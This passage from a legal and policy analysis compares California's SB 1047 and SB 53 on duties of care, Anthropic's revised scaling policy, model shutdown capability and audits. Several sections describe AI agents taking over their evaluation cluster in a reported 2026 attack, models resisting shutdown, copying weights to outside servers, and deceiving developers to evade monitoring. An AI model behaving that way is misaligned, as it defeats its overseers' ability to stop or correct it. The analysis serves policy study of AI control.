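Under SB 53, a company may take only modest precautions, however dangerous its model, as long as its framework covers the ten required topics and describes those precautions honestly, and the company follows them. The law still puts some pressure on companies with weak frameworks. Journalists, customers and employees can read and compare the frameworks. A company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so advertising a weak framework as a strong one would be legally risky.

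Like SB 53, SB 1047 let developers choose their own safeguards, and it did not make them liable for every catastrophe involving their models. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) makes SB 1047 sound more rigid than it was by contrasting its developer liability with SB 53's accountability without "prescriptive mandates". The main difference is that under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's choices inadequate. Wiener made a similar distinction when he said that SB 53 moved away from liability and towards transparency while making companies' voluntary commitments enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

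SB 53 still includes the idea of a duty in its introductory findings, where the Legislature explains its reasons. In Section 1(p) of the text on GovBuddy, the Legislature acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. "Due care" is another name for reasonable care. In Section 1(j), the Legislature expresses concern about AI systems developed without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". Findings can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but these create no obligation that the Attorney General could enforce. SB 53 therefore leaves due care to the companies, even though the Legislature acknowledged that transparency was not enough.

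### Anthropic's dropped pledge

A change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what this means in practice. The policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable, and committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

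Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which a precaution works only if everyone takes it. If one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

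The old pledge was less firm than it looked. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, earlier versions had an escape clause in case competitors did not adopt equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The new version kept the company's existing safeguards. It still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

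SB 53 did not directly regulate the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the law's duty to publish and justify changes applies only to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published that separate framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, to meet its legal obligations, and said that the older policy would remain voluntary. Its *Voluntary commitments* page still described the two documents this way after the policy was rewritten.

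A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a voluntary document and put more modest ones in the document that the state enforces. This weakens one of the main arguments for SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would formalise. It later predicted that the law would ensure companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly, and SB 53 did not prevent that. If it had secretly stopped following the policy while leaving it on its website, it might have broken the ban on misleading statements.

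The result would have been much the same if the pledge had been in the compliance framework. Anthropic would have had to follow any amendment procedure the framework set and publish the revised document with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy and discussed its reasons on the day it took effect, so it would have easily met the deadline. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it. More importantly, a company violates the law if it releases a model in breach of its pledge, but not if it withdraws the pledge first.

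SB 1047 would have required slightly less paperwork than SB 53. A developer would have had to publish a materially changed protocol within 30 days but would not have had to justify the change. The new protocol would still have had to meet the standard of reasonable care, and the Attorney General could have challenged it in court.

Anthropic would have had a good defence to such a challenge, because it had kept its existing protections and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. Dropping a conditional promise to pause would probably not have been a violation in itself. But the pledge would have mattered less, because section 22603(c) would already have prohibited using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and Anthropic could not have removed that rule by revising a document. The ban would not have replaced the whole pledge, since the earlier policy also covered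 training.

Anthropic's argument about competitors would have had mixed success under SB 1047. The bill's exclusion for publicly available information did not cover information from another covered model, so a developer could not have used it to excuse a release by showing that a competitor's equally powerful model gave the same dangerous instructions. The bill separately excluded harm that the developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether an attacker could have done the same damage without the developer. If a competing model with weaker safeguards was available, the developer could have argued that its own release made no difference. It is unclear from the bill's text which argument would have won.

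A general duty would also have made the argument less necessary. Anthropic feared falling behind companies that took fewer precautions, but SB 1047 would have imposed the same duty on every developer of a covered model. Developers that California law couldn't reach would still have been a problem. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if outside bodies governed all the relevant developers. Williams and Freund argue that by this reasoning the company should have pushed harder for regulation.

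The episode also shows how a legal duty could give companies a reason to understate the risks they find. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Under SB 53, a company can publish such an assessment and release the model, as long as its framework allows this. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have used the same assessment as evidence that the release was illegal. Williams and Freund describe a similar problem with Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold requiring costly safeguards or a pause. SB 1047's testing records and audits might have limited the problem but would not have removed it.

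### What negligence law still covers

Neither bill displaces existing law. SB 1047 preserved other duties and remedies in sections 22606(e) and 22608, and SB 53 does so in section 5(c). A person injured by a developer's carelessness can sue in California today, and a court can consider whether the developer took reasonable care.

SB 1047's supporters often made this point themselves to reassure people who thought the bill was radical. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes reasonable care as a duty that developers already had under ordinary law and that the bill clarified. thezvi called SB 1047 a transparency bill at heart. If they were right, SB 53 kept more of the earlier bill's value than the list of missing provisions suggests. But supporters had a reason to play down what was new, and the statutory duty would have changed the law in at least three ways.

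The most important difference is that SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a developer to fix or stop a violation before anyone was hurt, whereas a negligence claim generally requires an injury. The prospect of paying damages may be enough to make a company careful about ordinary accidents, but it works less well for catastrophes. A company worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the threat of a lawsuit is the same whether it does $20 billion of damage or $200 billion. Compensation also cannot bring back the dead. The case for a duty that applies in advance is therefore strongest for the harms that SB 1047 covered.

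The power would still have been hard to use. The Attorney General would have had to discover the problem, then persuade a judge that the company's own experts had misjudged a technical risk. thezvi, who wanted the bill to pass, thought it would be hard to get a court order before harm occurred. The duty might have had more effect inside companies, since executives considering a risky release would have had to ask whether it was legal as well as whether it followed their own policy.

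SB 1047's duty also covered misuse by other people, because it required care against harm that a model "materially enabled" as well as harm it caused. In an ordinary negligence case, a victim of an AI-assisted attack would first have to persuade the court that the developer owed a duty to strangers harmed by one of its users. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime, though they may do so if the crime was foreseeable. SB 1047 would have settled part of this question, but only the Attorney General could have sued under section 22606. Private victims would still have needed a claim under other law, though they could have cited the Legislature's decision in support of it.

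The third change is that developers have no duty under SB 53 to make harm traceable to their models. Section 22603(b)(4) of SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to do so. A victim who cannot show which model an attacker used may have no case against any developer, however careless it was.

Published frameworks may also help with private lawsuits, because a victim can use them as evidence that a company broke its promises or took fewer precautions than its competitors. thezvi expected SB 1047's protocols to serve this purpose, and SB 53's frameworks can too.

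The standard for judging a developer after a disaster would have been similar with or without SB 1047. The larger loss is the state's ability to require developers to meet that standard before a disaster happens.

### Was the duty too vague?

Opponents objected that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a technology this new. Judges and juries have a good idea of how a careful driver behaves because they drive and courts have decided many accident cases. They have no comparable experience of preventing an AI model from helping someone build a biological weapon. A company could follow its best scientific judgement and learn years later that a court disagreed.

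thezvi replied that American law uses the word "reasonable" everywhere because the alternatives are usually worse. Strict liability would punish careful companies along with careless ones. A detailed rulebook would need constant revision, and the government would have to know more about AI safety than the companies did. Under SB 1047 developers could choose their own methods and would have to defend them only if challenged.

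This is a good defence of flexible standards, but it does not fully answer the objection. Flexibility helps a company less when there is no accepted practice to follow, and a court would learn little from comparing developers if all of them are guessing. The objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2024, however. Anthropic and 11 other companies had adopted safety frameworks by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund. A court would now have more to compare, partly because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

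### Open-weight models

The most contentious objection came from Meta, which feared being held liable for what other people did with models whose weights it publishes.

Meta's worry had some basis in the text of SB 1047. The bill's cybersecurity requirement covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, but the duties of care in 22603(a)(8) and (b)(3) had no such limit, so they extended to copies on other people's computers.

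Supporters and opponents generally assumed that the developer would be responsible for cheap fine-tunes of its model, although the bill's wording seems to have excluded them by mistake. That gap would not have protected an open-weight developer much. If someone removed a copy's safeguards without fine-tuning it, the copy still counted as a derivative, whatever the cost. And the original model might itself have materially enabled the harm if its developer had released it in a form that people could easily make dangerous.

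thezvi answered that someone's misuse of a modified copy would not be enough to make the original developer liable. The developer's own failure to take care would have to have caused or materially enabled the harm. This is a fair account of the duties in (a)(8) and (b)(3). It fits the ban in (c) less well, because the ban depended on the remaining risk and did not mention the developer's care.

thezvi also accepted that the bill might stop some open releases. If a developer could not publish a model's weights without an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, he thought it should not publish them, and that existing liability already made doing so unwise. He considered this the one situation in which SB 1047 would substantially slow AI development.

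Both sides were partly right. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, suspend accounts and repair a safeguard that fails, but one that publishes them can do none of this for the copies other people hold, so it has to take its precautions before release. The same duty would have been harder to meet for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. At some level of capability, developers of open models might have been unable to meet it without new safeguards that survive modification.

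Opponents could also argue that the effect would begin well before that level. A company's lawyers might advise against any release whose legality was uncertain, including many that a court would have allowed. Open models benefit research and competition, but none of the four considerations in 22606(b) mentioned those benefits. A court could have considered them anyway, but a developer could not have been sure that it would.

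SB 53 avoids this problem by leaving the decision to the developer. A large developer must publish its risk assessments when it releases an open-weight model, but it does not have to show that the release is reasonably safe. Nobody can recall the weights if the assessment turns out to be wrong, so the case for a legal duty before release is especially strong for open models, even though the duty would have burdened their developers most.

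### Responsibility for what users do

Some opponents objected in principle to holding developers responsible for other people's crimes. Most general-purpose tools can help a criminal, and laptop manufacturers are not usually liable for cyberattacks committed with their laptops.

SB 1047 limited the developer's responsibility through exclusions, such as the one for publicly available information, and by requiring that the model cause or materially enable the harm. thezvi interpreted "materially enable" as requiring a significant contribution without which the attack would not have happened. A laptop would rarely meet that test because an attacker could easily use another one, but a model that gave a novice expertise unavailable elsewhere might well meet it.

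The test leaves some cases unclear. A model might cut a year of work on a weapon to a month for someone who could eventually have finished without the model's help. SB 1047 did not specify whether saving that much time would be a material contribution, so a court would have had to decide.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's expert-level help with a weapon if the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm. Large developers therefore still have to assess what other people might do with their models, but they have to take reasonable care to prevent such harm only to the extent that negligence law or their own frameworks require.

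## What would the full shutdown requirement have done?

SB 1047 mostly let developers choose their own precautions and judged the result by the standard of reasonable care. Shutdown was one of the few precautions the bill named. Section 22603(a)(2) required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. The developer would have decided when to use that capability, and the Attorney General could have forced a shutdown only by persuading a judge to order one. Newspapers usually call the capability a kill switch, which wrongly suggests that an official could have used it directly.

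### What had to stop

Section 22602(k) of the text the California Legislature passed defines a full shutdown as stopping all of the following:

- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model that the developer controls;
- every derivative of a covered model that the developer controls.

Unmodified copies count as derivatives, so the definition covers every copy the developer is running. It only requires those copies to stop operating. Under the bill, the developer could have kept the weights in storage and restarted the model after fixing the problem, without a waiting period or anyone's approval.

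The wording is less clear about companies with several models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a full shutdown as stopping all the covered models a developer controls. But the bill itself refers to "a covered model", and the duty arises each time a developer starts to train one, so a full shutdown more naturally means stopping one model and its derivatives. On that reading, a company with four models could stop the dangerous one and keep selling the others.

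The safety and security protocol also had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown (22603(a)(3)(H)). When shutting a model down, the developer had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure (22603(a)(2)(B)). The bill did not prescribe a shutdown method or define "promptly" in minutes or hours.

### What a developer would have needed to control

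Suppose a company sells access to a model through its own website. It also runs several hundred copies of the model as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to write software for its staff. A cloud provider offers the same model to business customers, and the company is still training it.

To stop all of this, the company first needs to know where every copy is running. Stopping the website is fairly simple, because the company can refuse all requests to the model. Stopping training takes a little more care, because large runs often restart automatically after a hardware fault and engineers have to disable the restart too. The internal agents may be the easiest to miss, since many employees can start them from many accounts. SB 1047's definition has no exception for internal use, so the company would have had to be able to stop those agents too.

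The cloud provider's copy is a harder case because the bill did not define "controlled". If the contract lets the company withdraw the model at any time, the company arguably controls that copy, but it may still need the provider's engineers to act quickly. If the provider has a right to keep the model running, the company probably does not control it. A company could therefore have narrowed its shutdown duty by signing away control. It would still have owed a duty of care over the provider's copy, and section 22604 gave operators of large computing clusters a separate shutdown duty.

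### Copies and programs out of reach

A full shutdown would not have affected copies held by other people, whether they had downloaded published weights or stolen them. SB 1047 dealt with theft mainly through its cybersecurity requirement, which could work only before the weights were stolen.

Shutting down a model may not end all the effects of an agent working on somebody else's computer. Most agents send a request to a model on the developer's servers each time they need to decide what to do next, so if the developer stops the model, they can make no more decisions. But an agent may have left ordinary programs running on the other machine, or changed settings and passwords there, and those would remain. If it has copied the model's weights to an outside machine, the copy can keep running without the developer's servers.

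The drafting mistake about inexpensive fine-tunes creates another gap. Read literally, the bill did not count a version fine-tuned for less than $10 million as a derivative, so a developer could have left its own versions of that kind running during a "full" shutdown. A court might have rejected that reading because it defeated the provision's purpose. Leaving those versions running would also have been hard to defend because the developer had a duty to take other appropriate measures.

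### Was a shutdown feasible?

Critics called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, publicly disparaged the bill, partly for its "technically infeasible requirements".

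The wording of SB 1047 resolves most of this objection for open models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the shutdown requirement does not apply to copies used by other people, because the developer does not control them. Developers of open models would therefore not have had to recall weights from other people's computers, which is impossible. They would only have needed to be able to stop their own training runs and copies.

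That made the requirement easy for open developers to meet, but it also meant little protection once they had released a model. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could have carried out a full shutdown while everyone else's copies kept running. Any real obstacle to open releases came from the bill's duties of care and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

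For models that stay on a company's own servers, the objection that shutdown is infeasible is weak if the model is passive, but stronger if it acts to keep itself running. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, which include an argument that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. It describes how, in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation. A shutdown procedure that relies on those computers to obey instructions might fail when the company needs it most. A company would want a second method that works without them, such as having data-centre staff cut the power.

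SB 1047 did not specify whether the shutdown capability had to work on a model that resisted. A court could reasonably have decided that a developer lacked the capability to shut a model down promptly if the model could prevent it. But the bill set no test for this, and developers might have disagreed about how much resistance to plan for.

### Would a shutdown hurt people who rely on the model?

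A hospital might use a model to summarise patients' records, and a power company might use it to plan repairs. If the developer suddenly shuts the model down, both lose it through no fault of their own. The more widely people use a model, the more harm a shutdown could do, and the more reluctant its developer will be to order one.

The bill's drafters recognized that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the bill would have required developers to consider that risk. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. An online shop that lost its customer-service chatbot would not have qualified. Even for a hospital, the developer would not have needed consent or had to give warning, and the provision did not bar a shutdown that would disrupt an essential service.

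This seems a sensible balance, because requiring consent could have made the shutdown capability useless in an emergency. But it left a difficult judgement to a company with its own reasons to keep the model running. The bill also did not require customers to have a backup. A careful developer would have worked out in advance which customers provided essential services and in what order to disconnect everyone. It might, for example, have stopped agents with internet access first and the hospital's record summaries last. The bill did not spell out such a plan, but without one a developer could hardly have taken infrastructure into account during a fast-moving incident.

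### Can companies already switch off their servers?

A company that runs a model on computers it owns or rents can already shut it down, and has commercial reasons to be able to. This is a good answer to claims that the requirement was impossible to meet, but it also suggests that the requirement was redundant. If SB 1047 had required only this, it would have changed very little.

Requiring developers to put their shutdown conditions in writing would have made more difference. RAND's report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' published safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalating risks and no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Under SB 1047, each developer would have had to set those conditions before training began, when it had no product to protect and no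 emergency to argue about.

Setting shutdown conditions in advance is useful because a shutdown can lose a company a lot of money. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $2.3 million an hour. An engineer who sees something alarming at night may hesitate to stop the product that earns it, particularly if the evidence is unclear. Acting is easier when senior managers have already approved the condition for a shutdown. The developer would also have had to ensure that its protocol was "implemented as written" (22603(a)(4)), so ignoring a condition would have broken the law.

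A developer could have tried to avoid this by writing conditions so narrow that nothing would ever meet them. But a court would have considered the quality of the protocol in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and the Attorney General could have read any conditions redacted from the public version. The conditions would still have differed between developers, because no agency had the job of setting common ones.

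Section 22603(a)(4) would also have required the developer to put senior staff in charge of making sure that staff and contractors followed the protocol. The bill did not specify who had to order a shutdown, but a named executive would have been accountable for whether the procedure existed and whether staff followed it.

SB 1047 never mentions shutdown drills, but its other requirements might have led developers to hold them. Developers would have had to re-evaluate their "capabilities" every year, and the annual audit would have covered all of section 22603. A company that had never tried to shut a model down would have struggled to show that it could do so promptly.

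The speed of a shutdown matters because agents work fast and in large numbers. A thousand agents that each take one action every ten seconds take 60,000 actions in ten minutes and more than a million in three hours. Most of those actions may be harmless, but a company that has to find the right people and passwords during the incident gives the agents much longer to do damage than one that has practised shutting them down.

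### Noticing a problem in time

The events of summer 2026 suggest that companies can act quickly once they know something is wrong, but that detecting the problem is harder. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, writes that AI companies moved quickly to lock their systems down after agents reached real systems outside their tests. She argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

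The attack on Hugging Face supports her point. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. OpenAI may have found out, or stopped the agents, before it told the public. But the first public warning came from Hugging Face, and a company cannot use its shutdown procedure to stop an attack it does not know its models are carrying out.

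SB 1047 would have helped only partly with this. Its shutdown duty would have applied from before training, so it would have covered a model still being tested. Its duty to make a model's actions traceable would have applied only once the developer used the model for something other than training or reasonable evaluation. A developer that had only tested a model might therefore have been required to be able to stop it, but not specifically to be able to recognise its actions. The bill's catch-all duty of care could have required this too, if a court had found that a careful company would monitor its tests more closely.

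### What SB 53 requires

The closest provision in current law is section 22757.12(a)(8) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The description does not have to include a shutdown procedure. A company could probably comply by writing that it will gather its senior staff, assess the incident and take proportionate measures.

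If a company committed in its framework to stopping a model within an hour of a specified event, that commitment would bind the company, like any other in the framework, until it revised the document. California can therefore enforce a good shutdown plan under SB 53 but cannot require a company to adopt one.

A response plan limited to what the law requires might also begin only after someone has been hurt, because loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without injuring anyone, though, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Section 22757.12(a)(10) requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, including a model's evasion of oversight, and a serious treatment of that risk would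 probably discuss how to stop the model.

SB 53's omission of a shutdown requirement was consistent with the study Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047. Jackson points out that this study, the Working Group's 2025 report, does not mention a kill switch.

### How the 2026 proposals would write the rule

The November 2026 recommendations are more specific than SB 1047 about what a developer must prepare. Companies would need "verified risk-containment protocols", according to the governor's announcement, reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would write these protocols with their cloud providers. The protocols would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access to the systems. Independent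 technical bodies would test them regularly, including by checking whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

Each of these details addresses something SB 1047 left open. Cloud providers would be part of the plan whether or not the developer "controlled" their copies, testing would be explicitly required, and a shutdown procedure that worked only if the model didn't resist would not be enough.

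The larger change is the state's power to order a shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, officials would need strong evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were at serious risk of losing control of a model. Al Bayan adds that the developer would be the first responsible for containing the problem, and that the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act.

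An order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it, but would have to obey in the meantime. This suits an incident that unfolds in hours, but it makes officials' mistakes more harmful, because a wrongly accused company would lose its service before it could argue its case.

The recommendations are meant to limit that harm. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, UA.News reports. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. It neither mentioned nor prevented smaller steps, such as cutting off a model's internet access.

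Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a site about managing AI risks, argues that authorising a shutdown is the easy part. Officials also need to know what evidence justifies one, who may order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The proposed testing would address the last concern, but the trigger is still vague, since a company and the state could easily disagree about whether a risk of losing control is "serious". SB 1047's written conditions could help. If a company had stated in advance that it would shut a model down after a particular event, and that event occurred, officials would have a much stronger case for ordering the shutdown themselves.

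However, the state's power would not enable a shutdown to reach more machines. Al Bayan notes that the November report treats full shutdown as a last resort and acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

A proposed ballot initiative would give emergency powers to a specialist body instead. The California Attorney General's *REGULATES CERTAIN LARGE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE (AI) COMPANIES* (2026), the official summary of the measure, describes a California AI Safety Commission of seven appointed members with specified expertise. The commission could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature on policy and spending. Companies would also have to notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities, and it could delay the expansion in limited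 circumstances. This would give it a chance to intervene before a more dangerous model was running.

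## What would mandatory audits have checked, and what stands in their place?

Section 22603(e) of SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it was following its own shutdown plan and safety protocol. SB 53 does not require audits, although one of its drafts did. California therefore gave up mandatory audits twice in less than a year, first when the governor vetoed SB 1047 and again when the legislature amended SB 53.

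### The annual audit

The audits would have started on 1 January 2026. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, the auditor had to check compliance with "the requirements of this section", meaning all of section 22603. That section contained almost every duty the bill placed on developers, including cybersecurity, the shutdown capability, the safety and security protocol, testing, safeguards and incident reports. A company became a developer by training a covered model, so it would have needed an audit even if only its own staff used the model.

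The auditor could see whatever unredacted material the job required, and then had to write a report containing:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any failures to comply that the auditor had found, and any recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Internal controls are the ways a company makes sure people follow its rules. A company might require its head of safety to approve each release. SB 1047 required auditors to examine the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for compliance, so a competent auditor would have checked both that the company had a head of safety and whether executives ever overruled that person, and why.

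The developer had to publish the report and send the Attorney General a copy. It could redact passages only as reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the full version, which the public could not then obtain through a public records request. The bill set no deadline for publication, so a developer with an unfavorable report might have delayed publishing it.

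A bad audit report would have had no automatic consequences, and nothing in 22603(e) would have stopped the developer from releasing the model. But the Attorney General, whose office has few AI specialists who could inspect a laboratory, would have had a signed account of what had gone wrong and could have used it in court.

Audits would have begun a year before the Government Operations Agency's deadline of 1 January 2027 for issuing binding requirements for them. Until the agency issued those requirements, auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow. The audit provisions also contain two wrong cross-references. One directs auditors to the subdivision on computing thresholds for their regulations, but the audit regulations are in the next subdivision. The other makes auditors liable to fines for breaching the paragraph on publication, which is the developer's duty.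 The drafters presumably meant the next paragraph, which bans auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. The second mistake would probably have mattered little, because a separate clause covered auditors who broke the other audit rules intentionally or recklessly. Fines were capped at $100,000 for a repeat violation and $10 million in total for related violations.

### Checking the company and testing the model

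An audit of this kind is different from an evaluation, in which testers probe what a model can do. Trying to get weapons instructions out of a model doesn't show whether the company guards the model's weights. An auditor can check that by reading the access logs, and may not need to use the model at all.

A company can follow its protocol fully and still release a dangerous model, because the protocol itself may be weak. A company could also break half the promises in its protocol and, with luck, still produce a harmless model.

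Because SB 1047 required objectively worded protocols and repeatable test records, much of the audit would have been ordinary checking. An auditor would have checked, for example, whether the company ran the tests it said it would run and whether it reported every incident within 72 hours.

The distinction does not hold for the duties of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk, however. These were also in section 22603, so the auditor had to assess compliance with them too. Records cannot settle whether a remaining risk is unreasonable. An auditor might have only summarised the developer's evidence, or might have brought in biologists to repeat the tests. The bill did not specify which, so the depth of the audit would have depended heavily on regulations, which were never written.

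### The senior officer's signature

Alongside the audit, section 22603(f) required the developer to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first statement was due within 30 days of the developer first releasing the model, or first using it for something other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. Another was due every year for as long as the model remained in commercial or public use.

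In a written statement, a senior officer had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable. More unusually, the officer also had to assess the risk that the protocol might not be enough to prevent those harms even if the company complied with it.

The officer would also have had to describe how he or she verified compliance, including the documents read and the outside parties the company relied on, with their contact details. This would have made it harder to sign without checking. If the company later turned out to have skipped its tests, the Attorney General could have compared the officer's description with the records.

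The bill exempted protocols and audit reports from the Public Records Act, but not these statements, so journalists might have obtained some of them, subject to the Act's ordinary exceptions.

SB 53 requires no such annual signature from a named executive. Large developers must describe their internal governance and may not make materially false statements about their compliance.

### How SB 53 lost its audit

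The version of SB 53 in print on 8 July 2025 had no audit requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added one on 16 July and approved the bill 9–0 over renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared unaudited developers to students grading their own exams. It relied on the Working Group's report, which called third-party risk assessment "essential". The committee also argued that accountability should not wait for a catastrophe. It acknowledged that there were few AI auditors and delayed the audit requirement until 2030 to give the market time to grow.

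The audit it proposed was much narrower than SB 1047's. The auditor would have reported on whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety protocol, according to the bill digests that CalMatters reproduces. The auditor would not have had to decide whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary that "fairly presents, in all material respects" the outcome, a phrase from the standard opinion that accountants give on a company's books.

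The committee did add one check on quality, under which auditors would have considered whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices. A finding that a protocol was too vague to audit would have reduced the incentive SB 53 gives developers to make vague promises.

The audit requirement lasted about six weeks. LegiScan's *CA SB53* shows that the Assembly's appropriations committee sent the bill on to be amended on 29 August, and that the Assembly amended it on 2 and 5 September. The 2 September amendment probably removed the audit, since Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, which carries a correction dated 5 September, reports that it had disappeared the week before. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the audit first among the provisions that had been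 narrowed or dropped "to address opposition concerns".

### What the state can find out now

A company that breaks its SB 53 commitments could be exposed by an insider, by the incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use that the state receives, or by anyone who compares its published framework with its public conduct. Apart from what insiders reveal, this information comes from the company itself or covers only what happens in public. Transformer concluded that enforcement had become more "trust" than "verify" because catching violations would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up, which slightly overstates that dependence.

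Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to log every copy staff make of its model weights and to review the logs each week. The reviewer leaves and isn't replaced, so the reviews stop for six months. The company is breaking the law and could be fined up to $1 million, but nothing reportable has happened because nobody has been hurt. The published framework still lists weekly reviews, and readers have no reason to doubt it, but an auditor would have asked for the logs.

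The Attorney General can demand documents in an investigation, but something has to prompt the investigation first. SB 1047 would have let the office see the unredacted protocol and audit report on request, without suspecting anything. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but gives the Attorney General no similar right to see them.

Poor detection weakens the penalty too. If the state discovers one violation in ten, a $1 million fine costs a company an average of $100,000 per violation, which a large frontier developer would barely notice. An audit could have made the same fine several times more effective by catching more violations.

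SB 53 still covers third parties in its provisions on the framework and the transparency report, but these are outside evaluators of models and safeguards, not auditors of legal compliance. The July draft called for much more detail about these evaluators: how long they had with the model before release, whether they were independent, and how the developer had limited their work or what they could disclose. Without those details, a thorough outside evaluation and a rushed one can look much the same in a report.

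Outside evaluators are also less free to speak than they would have been under the July draft, which would have barred large developers from using contracts to keep firms that assess catastrophic risk from going to the Attorney General. The whistleblower section that passed covers only certain employees.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, is more generous. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The government can verify some claims, but SB 53 gives it no routine way to check the basic one, that a company is following its framework. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and that SB 53 should not be the last word.

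### SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither requires developers to undergo audits, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise.

Section 8898.4(a)(3) of the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that the law does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit in order to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework".

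SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. Each designated organisation must report to the agency and the Legislature every year on its methods and funding, but it need not report what it found at any company.

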